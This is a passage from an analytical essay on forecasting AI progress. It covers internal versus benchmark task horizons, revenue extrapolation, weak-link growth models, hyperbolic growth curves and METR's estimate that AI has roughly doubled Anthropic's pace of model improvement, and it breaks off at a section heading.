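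Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. That could explain part of the gap in the second row, where the best model may belong to a different company from the one whose employees used it. It can't explain the figures of 33 and 41, which compare each company's internal results with benchmark estimates for matching models. Naam complains, with some justification, that Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR see internal evidence and then redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic has said that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so the figure can't be converted into an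 unassisted success rate.

The third objection is that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or get an unworkable idea to work. If 15 percent of tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. On METR's curve, with a typical β of 0.86, that cuts the 80 percent horizon to a fifth of its length. If more than 20 percent are impossible, even a perfect agent has no 80 percent horizon. Naam reasonably prefers 80 percent because real work needs reliability, but a comparison at 50 percent would be much less vulnerable to this objection, since the same 15 percent would shorten the 50 percent horizon by only a third.

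Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's 30-minute tasks are almost as easy for AI as its 2-minute ones. If the same is true of tasks inside the companies, a small gain in AI ability could raise Google's figure from nine minutes to 30 and cut its ratio from 41 to 12.

The other problem is that the two time estimates may assume different familiarity with the code. METR times people who are new to a project, while a researcher at OpenAI knows the code. For its original 2025 paper, METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems. If OpenAI's classifier estimates the time an insider would need, a 16-minute task corresponds to between 80 minutes and almost five hours on METR's scale, and the ratio of 33 falls to between 2 and 7. OpenAI describes the estimate only as the time a human would take, so the correction may be smaller. It could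 still matter more than any of the objections Naam lists.

### A gap in level or a gap in growth?

If AI is 33 times worse at real tasks than at test tasks but improves equally fast at both, its performance on real tasks lags by a fixed delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so the delay is about 18 months if horizons double every 3.6 months. If AI improves more slowly at real tasks, the delay keeps growing.

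There is good evidence of a gap in level between benchmark tasks and real work. OpenAI's October figures imply a 50 percent horizon of a little over two hours, while METR reported around 40 hours the following month. Some of this eighteenfold difference may come from the choice of human times, since insiders' and newcomers' times could differ by more than the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found for systematic errors. But according to Newsroom America, OpenAI acknowledges that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

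For the growth rate, the answer depends on which success rate one chooses. The same fit to OpenAI's March figures gives:

| Implied horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80 percent success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50 percent time horizon on real tasks grew somewhat more slowly than METR's recent trend but faster than its older trend of doubling every seven months. The 80 percent horizon barely grew, which agrees with Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. But an error of two percentage points in the October figure for two-to-four-hour tasks could turn that small rise into a fall or a doubling. With the same error, the doubling time of the 50 percent horizon would stay between 4.4 and 6.3 months.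 Both estimates also reflect any changes in the tasks that researchers delegated.

Faisal reports that the gap has roughly tripled since June, which slower improvement alone can't explain. METR's horizon would grow 2.2-fold between June and October if it doubled every 3.6 months. For the gap to triple, either the internal horizon fell by more than a quarter or the benchmark-based estimate grew faster than METR's trend. *AI 2027* assumes doubling times that keep getting shorter, so a gap measured against its forecast would widen even if AI improved equally fast on tests and at work.

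The growth rate matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, METR's 50 percent horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months. Starting from OpenAI's figure of two hours and 13 minutes, it would take 35 months at the same rate, or 49 months with a doubling time of five months. Reaching 40 hours from there would take 15 months at the faster rate and 21 at the slower one.

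## Extrapolating revenue, and its link to economic output

Customers who pay for AI have decided that it is useful to them. Revenue is harder to game than a benchmark score, because a company can train a model to do well on a benchmark but can't easily get people to keep paying for a model that doesn't help them. Revenue is also measured in dollars, so a forecaster can compare extrapolated revenue directly with GDP, without guessing how many hours of time horizon it takes to change an economy.

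### From $20 billion to $100 trillion

The simplest revenue forecast extends AI companies' sales until they are as large as the world economy. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a December 2025 post by the AI Futures Project, starts from revenue of about $20 billion a year for the leading AI companies and growth of 4.1-fold a year. The time to reach $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world's GDP, is

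T = ln(100,000/20)/ln(4.1) = 8.52/1.41 ≈ 6.0 years

which gives a date around the end of 2031.

As with training compute, the growth rate matters much more than the starting point. If revenue had been $40 billion instead of $20 billion, the date would come only six months earlier. The date would move to late 2033 if revenue tripled each year, and to 2038 if it doubled.

The AI Futures Project gives this forecast some weight but trusts it less than its own model, which extrapolates METR's time horizons. It concedes that the calculation is somewhat silly, because every earlier technology sector that grew this fast eventually levelled off. AI might be an exception, since in principle it could do every kind of work.

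A similar calculation from 2025 has a nearer target, an economic effect worth 20 percent of American GDP, or about $6 trillion a year. It starts from $10 billion of AI revenue in the United States, tripling each year, and assumes that each dollar of revenue comes with ten dollars of output, because AI companies capture only part of the value they create. Revenue then has to reach $600 billion, a 60-fold rise that takes 3.7 years and gives a date in 2029. If each dollar of revenue comes with only three dollars of output, the date is about a year later. The forecaster expected growth to slow, and gave the extrapolation only about a 35 percent chance of holding until then.

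### Whose revenue, and does growth slow with size?

The forecast depends on whose revenue the forecaster extrapolates. The revenues of OpenAI and Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, have grown at different rates, so their trends reach any given figure in different years. Nvidia's sales also depend on what AI companies expect to earn later, because those companies buy chips in advance, largely with investors' money. The revenue of companies that sell AI to its final users is probably a better guide, because those users pay for what the models can already do.

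A more serious objection is that growth usually slows as a company gets bigger. Most successful start-ups grow extremely fast for only a short period, so a straight line on a logarithmic chart is a poor default. This is a milder version of the "trillion pound baby" objection. But past companies don't provide a usable alternative forecast. None has ever grown to the size of the world economy, so a forecaster who relied only on their record would have to conclude that AI never will, however capable it becomes.

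The main reason to expect AI companies to differ from other start-ups is that their product keeps changing. An ordinary start-up finds a product that sells, then grows until it has reached most of the likely buyers. An AI company releases a better model every few months, and each one may do work that the last one could not. If revenue were still more than doubling every year at $100 billion, that would be good evidence that new models keep opening new markets. It would also mean that forecasting revenue requires forecasting capability, which is why some forecasters prefer to extrapolate capability directly.

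### Anthropic's third quarter

Revenue growth can change sharply from one quarter to the next. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company earned $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Its quarterly growth slowed from about 144 percent in the second quarter to about 47 percent in the third.

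Raising a quarterly growth factor to the fourth power gives the annual factor. Growth of 144 percent multiplies revenue by 2.44 each quarter and by 2.44⁴, or 35, each year. Quarterly growth of 47 percent multiplies it by 1.47⁴, or 4.7, each year. The next table starts from the third quarter's annualised revenue of $68 billion and extrapolates it to $100 trillion.

| Growth rate used | Growth per year | Date revenue reaches $100 trillion |
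|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2026 | 35-fold | August 2028 |
| Average over the past year | 12-fold | July 2029 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 4.7-fold | May 2031 |
| Rate used by the AI Futures Project | 4.1-fold | October 2031 |
| Doubling every year | 2-fold | Early 2037 |

Adding one more quarter of data moves the date by two years and eight months. All of these dates assume that growth stops slowing. On a logarithmic scale, quarterly growth fell by 57 percent between the second quarter and the third. If it kept falling by 57 percent every quarter, Anthropic's revenue would level off at about $23 billion a quarter, far below $100 trillion.

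Two growth rates are too few to establish such a pattern, and the second quarter may have been the unusual one. Over the whole year, growth averaged 87 percent a quarter. Even in the slower third quarter, revenue grew a little faster than the AI Futures Project had assumed for the leading companies combined. But one company can outgrow its sector by winning customers from rivals, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI companies' revenue typically grows about threefold a year, with Anthropic as an outlier.

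The forecast also depends on why growth slowed. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters. Without them, growth would have been about 52 percent, so they explain only a small part of the change. Anthropic also bought a lot of computing power on short contracts, which Nolan reports cost significantly more than its long-term deals. A company that pays such prices is probably short of capacity, so some of the slowdown may reflect a lack of data centres rather than a lack of demand. Buying more capacity is expensive. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, and ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of it falls due within twelve months. That is about a year's revenue at the company's third-quarter rate.

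### Why revenue and value part ways

Even a correct revenue forecast can mislead about AI's effect on the economy. Revenue is price times quantity, and the price of AI is falling. Suppose a company halves its price and its customers use 50 percent more. Its revenue falls by a quarter, although customers get more AI for less money. Usage would have to double to keep revenue level.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) shows that information technology's share of American value added has stayed below 5 percent since 1985, even as computers spread to almost every workplace. Prices fell fast enough to outweigh the growth in use. Measuring the importance of computers by their share of the economy would therefore have understated it.

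Users also keep much of the benefit. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and others, who used online choice experiments to measure how much people would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots. The estimated benefit to users was substantially larger than the companies' revenues. GDP mostly counts what people pay, however, so this doesn't justify multiplying revenue by ten to estimate GDP. If someone gets $50 a month of benefit from a free chatbot, neither revenue nor GDP goes up by $50.

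Revenue can also overstate AI's contribution, because AI companies sell to each other and adding up their revenues counts the same money more than once. Suppose a family pays $100 for a tutoring app. The app's maker pays $60 of that to an AI company, which pays $40 to a cloud provider, which spends $25 on chips. The four companies together report $225 in revenue, but GDP counts only the value each one adds, which totals $100. So $100 trillion in AI revenue would not necessarily mean that AI produced nearly everything in the world economy.

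Spending on AI can also replace other spending. If a firm replaces a $100 translation contract with a $20 AI subscription, AI revenue rises by $20, but the firm gets the same translations as before. The economy gains when the firm spends the $80 it saved on something else and the translators find other work. How much it gains depends on what that other work is worth, which AI revenue doesn't measure.

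### Weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that total output would rise surprisingly little if AI made one kind of work extremely cheap, because production depends on *weak links*, tasks that are necessary and hard to replace with others. The idea goes back to a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, who named his model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

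Divide all work into two equally important halves that produce Y₁ and Y₂. Total output is

Y = (½·Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·Y₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where σ is the *elasticity of substitution*. It measures how readily firms use more of one kind of work and less of the other when their relative price changes. When σ is below 1, the two are poor substitutes and production needs both.

Let σ be ½. Both exponents then equal −1, and the formula simplifies to

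Y = 2·Y₁·Y₂/(Y₁ + Y₂)

If each half starts at 1 and AI improves only the first, this gives the same curve as the computation with two necessary parts in the first section. Unlimited output in half of all work would therefore only double the total.

More generally, if AI makes unlimited a set of tasks that accounts for a share s of all costs, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

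| Work made unlimited | Share of costs | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work | one third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of all work | 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, at which unlimited cognitive work would raise GDP by 19 percent. They get the share of one third by assuming that cognitive work earns half of all labour income. In the table, raising σ to 0.75 increases the gain to 238 percent, and at a σ of 1 the gain would have no limit.

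The formula leaves out what happens to the people whose work AI has taken over. In the example with two halves, suppose each half employs half of the workforce. Once AI does the first half, the workers from that half could move to the second and double its output. Total output would then be four times the original level instead of twice. But many of them couldn't switch easily. A laid-off accountant would need time to retrain as an electrician, for example, so the short-run gain should be closer to a doubling.

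### Slow and fast growth from the same model

These are one-time gains. Jones and Tonetti built a second model to find out how fast growth could become. In this model, machines gradually take over more tasks, including producing new ideas. They calibrated the model to the history of automation in two ways.

In the first version, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950. Economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than on the old trend. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they did in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some necessary tasks always require people. Jones and Tonetti regard these two versions as extremes. The faster one starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent,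 but actual American growth in the early 2020s was well below that, apart from the rebound after the pandemic.

The slow version has strong historical support. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that an ordinary desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2 percent a year, as it has since 1870. Anyone who had correctly extrapolated computing power in 1970 and assumed that the economy would follow would have greatly overestimated growth. Jones adds that growth might have slowed without computers, in which case AI too might have a large effect without raising the growth rate.

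However, the calibration depends on a rough measurement, which Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". Nobody has recorded which tasks were automated and when, so they asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far they had been automated in each period. At ChatGPT's rates, machines in American business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers did. If the true rate of automation was half as high, that lower bound falls to 0.1 points. The simulation's dates depend on how fast machines improve, so they could easily be off by decades.

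Critics object more to how slowly the model automates the remaining work. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects annual growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario of the version of the model it discusses, because automation could come earlier than Jones considers. In Jones and Tonetti's own model, weak-link tasks hold growth back only while people have to do them, because people improve slowly. A low σ therefore stops limiting growth once machines can do every task.

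In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) sees these weak links as the main reason economists and AI researchers disagree so widely. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) lists published forecasts in which AI adds from 0.1 to 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade. If growth would otherwise be 2 percent, the economy would be 23 percent larger after ten years at the low end and 16 times as large at the high end.

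### How GATE gets faster growth

Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model is near the high end, projecting a world economy ten times larger by the time of full automation in 2034. *GATE* (2025) describes the model's three parts. The first predicts AI's capability from its computing power and algorithms. The second turns capability into the share of tasks that AI can do. The third is a growth model in which people choose how much to invest. Investment buys computing power, which automates more tasks, which raises output and pays for more investment.

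The growth comes mainly from what automation does to investment. In an ordinary economy, adding machines has diminishing returns, because there are only so many people to work with them. If machines account for 35 percent of costs, a standard growth model implies that doubling their number raises output by only about 27 percent. But if AI can do everything that workers do, the economy can build more labour as well as more machines, and doubling both doubles output. From then on,

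growth rate = i·(Y/K) − δ

where i is the share of output that the economy invests, Y/K is output per unit of capital, and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. Jones and Tonetti's starting values, which are fairly typical of a rich country, are 20 percent for i, 0.4 for Y/K and 5 percent for δ. They give growth of 3 percent. If the economy invested half of its output, growth would be 15 percent, and if better technology also doubled output per unit of capital, it would be 35 percent. Chips become obsolete much faster than buildings, so the real figures would be lower at the same rate of investment.

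Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* confirms that enormous investment helps drive the model's results. Epoch AI also tried a version in which investors are uncertain about AI and workers have difficulty changing jobs, and ended up thinking that explosive growth was possible in more scenarios than it had expected. The economist Ben Golub, in a review that Epoch AI published, welcomes the model as "a starting point to argue about" but calls some of its assumptions controversial, including those about adjustment costs, the extra costs of changing investment quickly (Golub, in *GATE review*). The model is also likely to do badly once automation is complete, because training in the model does almost nothing except automate the tasks that people do now.

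In both GATE and the model of Jones and Tonetti, growth explodes if machines can eventually do every task. The two differ on when this will happen because they extrapolate different quantities. Jones and Tonetti extend the rate at which the economy has automated tasks since 1950. GATE extends computing power and, like Cotra's report, uses comparisons with the brain to estimate how much of it full automation requires, so its forecast has the same uncertainty about that requirement. The history of automation is more closely tied to economic output, but it includes no technology that could do every task. The compute trend may capture such a technology, but only if the brain-based estimate is roughly right.

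### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a general account of AI on the delay between a new capability and its widespread use. They distinguish four stages. In *invention*, researchers develop a general method, such as the large language model. In *innovation*, companies turn it into products for particular uses. In *adoption*, a person or firm decides to use one of these products. In *diffusion*, its use spreads through society while people adapt their organisations, laws and habits to it.

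Benchmarks and training compute mostly track invention. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the stages after invention to take decades, as they did for electricity. Factories gained little when they replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The gains came after owners redesigned their buildings and work around many small motors. Hospitals, banks and other organisations where mistakes are serious will take even longer to adopt AI, because they need evidence that a system is reliable, and much of that evidence has to come from cautious use.

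Critics reply that AI spreads faster because it is software. Hundreds of millions of people began using chatbots within a few years on devices they already owned. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that counting users exaggerates diffusion, because someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as much as someone who uses one all day.

Revenue gives some indication of how much customers use AI, because heavy users generally pay more than light ones. Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold in a year, which would be unlikely if its own customers were adopting AI slowly. But $68 billion a year is less than 0.1% of world GDP. Electricity also grew very quickly in its first markets while most of the economy changed little.

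Another reply is that capable enough AI would not need the long reorganisation. An AI that could do everything a remote worker does could take over a job as a new employee would, and could help to rebuild the firm's procedures around itself. New companies could also start with AI and take business from older ones that were slow to change. This seems right about an AI that could replace a remote worker completely, though even that would not remove delays outside the firm, such as clinical trials and building permits. It is less convincing about today's agents, which still fail at more than half of the longer tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them. The four stages are therefore a good guide to the effects of current models, but they can't rule out a much faster transition later, because they are based on technologies, such as the electric motor, that could not help firms to reorganise.

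### What firms and workers report

Evidence from 2026 shows that AI is widely used but has had little measured effect so far. Most executives in the survey by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, saw no effect on their firms. About two-thirds of the executives used AI themselves, but average use was only about an hour and a half a week, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about counting users.

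Cunningham and colleagues report that the executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, but output by only 0.8 percent. Firms would then need less labour, so the figures imply a small fall in employment, of about 0.6 percent. The executives apparently expect to use some of the gain to employ fewer people instead of producing more.

In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers reported far larger gains, estimating that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. These estimates are probably somewhat too high, since developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. But large gains for programmers are compatible with small gains for the economy. If software accounts for 2 percent of costs and AI doubles the output of everyone who makes it, GDP rises by only 1 percent under the weak-link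 formula with a σ of ½.

Studies of young workers' employment have produced conflicting results. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to compare occupations by their exposure to AI. Their first estimate, from August 2025, was that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones since late 2022, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held up. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations to official records. They found no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out average changes of more than about 1 percent.

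Both findings could be correct. The Danish figures average over workers of all ages, so they could hide a fall among the youngest, who make up a small part of the workforce. Firms that expect to need fewer people usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, and a hiring freeze hits new entrants to the labour market first. Firms in Denmark and the United States also differ in how they hire and how quickly they took up AI. But AI may not be responsible for all of the American decline. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and began to cut back in 2022, when interest rates rose and before ChatGPT came out. The Stanford comparison allows for shocks that affect a whole firm, but not for every other reason a firm might hire fewer junior programmers.

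Weak links also make employment a poor early indicator of automation. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon be better at reading scans. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more. Jones explains that reading scans is only one of a radiologist's tasks. When a machine does most of the tasks in a job, pay can rise because the remaining tasks can become more valuable, but pay falls when the machine does all of them, as a self-driving car might for a taxi driver. Employment in an occupation could therefore grow for years while AI takes over one task after another, and then drop quickly when it takes over the last.

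## Feedback that speeds a trend up or breaks it

An exponential trend has a constant growth rate, while an S-curve's growth rate falls. Feedback can make the growth rate rise. If a larger population has more ideas, and better ideas make it possible to feed more people, the population's growth rate rises as it gets larger. If better AI models speed up AI research, the time between generations of models may shrink.

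### Growth that reaches infinity

Suppose a quantity x grows according to

dx/dt = k·x^p

where k and p are constants. If p is 1, this is ordinary exponential growth. If p is above 1, the growth rate k·x^(p−1) rises along with x. With a starting value x₀ and a starting growth rate g₀, the solution is

x(t) = x₀·(1 − (p − 1)·g₀·t)^(−1/(p−1))

The bracket shrinks to zero, and x becomes infinite, at the time

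T = 1/((p − 1)·g₀)

For example, if p is 2 and x initially grows by 5 percent a year, T is 20 years. The first doubling takes ten years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into the 20 years. Exponential growth, however fast, fits only a finite number of doublings into any finite period.

No real population or economy becomes infinite, so a trend of this kind must break before T, but we can't tell from the equation how or when. Even a small difference between p and 1 also matters a lot in the long run. After x has grown tenfold, the growth rate is 58 percent higher than at the start if p is 1.2, and 37 percent lower if p is 0.8.

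### The population formula of 1960

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, at the University of Illinois, published the doomsday formula mentioned earlier. They had fitted it to estimates of world population covering about two thousand years:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the year. The population becomes infinite when t reaches 2026.87, about 318 days into 2026, which matches 13 November to within rounding. Differentiating the formula shows that the number of people added each year is proportional to N^2.01, so p is almost exactly 2.

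| Start of year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

For three decades the formula's population estimates were slightly too low, and in 1990 the estimate was only 6 percent off. By 2020 the estimate was 3.4 times the actual population, and the formula implied that the population was growing by 14 percent a year. Women aged 15 to 49 make up about a quarter of the world's population, so roughly three in five of them would have had to give birth that year.

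The economist Michael Kremer later suggested why population might have followed such a curve for so long. More people produce more inventions, better technology produces more food, and more food keeps more children alive. The last link failed because parents chose to have smaller families as incomes rose and fewer children died. Births per woman fell from about five in the early 1960s to about 2.3 today, and population growth peaked at slightly above 2 percent a year in the late 1960s. Inventions still raised harvests, as the Green Revolution showed, but larger harvests no longer led to faster population growth.

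This was barely visible in the 1960 data for the whole world, but it was visible in data for the richest countries, where birth rates had been falling for generations. Demographers had described the pattern by the 1940s. The world had about 8.3 billion people on 13 November 2026.

### Roodman's extrapolation of world output

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fits a similar equation to estimates of world economic output going back to 10,000 BC. The model includes random shocks, such as plagues and recessions, so it produces a range of dates for when output becomes infinite instead of a single date, with a median of 2047.

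Output could more plausibly grow this way than population, because people who have fewer children can still build machines and pay for research. But recent decades fit the equation badly. The world economy grew by about 5 percent a year in the 1960s and has grown by only about 3 percent a year since. With 3 percent growth and Roodman's estimate of about 1.55 for p, the formula for T gives infinite output in about 60 years. For that to happen by 2047, the economy would have had to be growing by more than 6 percent a year in 2020.

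Roodman took the fit as evidence against assuming that steady growth is the normal state of the world economy, though he didn't take the infinity literally. Falling fertility probably explains some of the recent slowdown, since research depends on the number of human researchers. Machines that could do research would remove that dependence.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed outside evidence on whether AI already speeds up its own development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked from 12 August to 29 October with staff equal to about two and a half full-time people. They examined the company's data on staffing, training compute, AI use and benchmark scores, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment. *Twice as Fast,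 Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models itself.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. The 95 percent interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well.

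When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. Brinsa adds that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025, which makes the change look larger. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump, when Anthropic released its Mythos model, with no lasting change in pace. But adding the unreleased models makes that explanation hard to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

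METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, while other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Anthropic's employees disagreed about AI's share, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers reported "signs of life".

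Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR reports that Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say where it relied on such evidence but not what the evidence was. The doubling therefore rests partly on a measurement with a wide range and partly on the judgement of people who saw evidence they could not publish.

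Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In August the company published a document saying that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold.

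### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by far more than twofold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Her argument starts from effective compute, whose growth rate is the sum g_C + g_A, where g_C is the growth rate of training compute and g_A that of algorithms. If the sum doubles while g_C stays the same, g_A has to rise by a factor of

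2 + g_C/g_A

This factor is 3 if compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if algorithms used to contribute two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because the speed-up may be smaller than twofold and AI may not have caused all of it.

This step assumes that the AECI rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. If Anthropic has recently focused on the kinds of tasks in the index, the index could rise faster without an equal improvement in algorithms generally.

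Cotra then asks how much more research labour it would take to find better algorithms two to three times as fast. She assumes that labour and compute for experiments are about equally important:

algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × compute for experiments)

If compute stays on its old path, labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up, a factor of 4 to 9. Squaring makes this result very sensitive to METR's estimate. The next table assumes that training compute and algorithms contributed equally in the past.

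| Overall speed-up due to AI | Algorithmic progress | Research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 times as fast | 2.6 times as much |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

The answer also depends on how important labour is relative to compute for experiments. If algorithmic progress is proportional to labour raised to the power 0.3 instead of 0.5, a two- to threefold speed-up takes 10 to 39 times as much labour. If compute for experiments doesn't matter, the same speed-up takes only 2 to 3 times as much.

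The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour that could double the pace at first no longer can several months later. Cotra raises her estimate to about 10 times for this reason and calls the figure very uncertain.

The correction could easily be larger. Suppose research effort, meaning labour and compute combined, had to double every year to keep algorithms improving at a steady rate. If algorithms now improve three times as fast, effort has to double three times a year. After six months at the new pace, it must have doubled once more than it would have on the old path. If labour counts for half of effort, that takes another fourfold increase in labour, so the 9 becomes 36. If algorithms improve only twice as fast, the same calculation turns the 4 into 8. Cotra's estimate of 10 is near the bottom of that range, so it holds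 only if the faster pace is very recent or ideas are getting harder to find only slowly.

In Cotra's picture, a tenfold speed-up of labour gives each researcher ten days of thinking, reading and coding for every calendar day. This helps much more than hiring ten times as many researchers, because ten people can't do a task in a tenth of the time.

She finds that the estimate agrees well with Anthropic staff's reports that AI makes them about 12 times faster. But Brinsa explains that the 12 comes from informal polls in which employees voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. METR's first developer trial showed that people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026, but the company's *When AI builds itself* calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity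 gain.

Other researchers had expected much less. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines the speed-up as Cotra does and describes even a fourfold one as very unlikely at the time. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who has studied the question closely, expected AI to make overall progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. Either AI has become far more useful to researchers within months, or some of the acceleration has another cause.

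### Compute, hard ideas and human decisions

Compute for experiments is the most likely other cause of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company also needs compute to try out ideas before it trains a model. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company has a strong reason to give its researchers more compute when they suddenly have more ideas to test. Taking this into account reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80 percent to less than half.

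Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and compute has an exponent of 0.45. Under this formula, tripling algorithmic progress takes 7.4 times as much labour if compute for experiments stays on its old path, 4.2 times as much if that compute doubles, and three times as much if it triples.

Anthropic did buy a lot of computing power at short notice in the third quarter, though some of it will have gone to serving customers. Knowing how much went to experiments would largely settle the disagreement. If Tadepalli is right, AI can still have made the extra compute worth buying, but progress would slow once the company could no longer buy more.

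Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the assessment counts against only the most extreme view of this bottleneck, that extra labour barely helps unless training compute also grows faster. The assessment doesn't test the more moderate view that compute would cap progress at several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also work only in very large models, so researchers couldn't discover them until someone could afford to train such models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

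OpenAI's data show that activity can grow much faster than progress. By mid-August, the agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday, up from less than one before June. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since tracking began. Yet OpenAI says that the overall pace of progress "likely won't keep pace with these specific metrics". As agents take over more of the work, researchers spend more time on whatever agents do badly, and that work increasingly limits progress. At OpenAI, people still decide which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what agents write.

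### When the loop sustains itself

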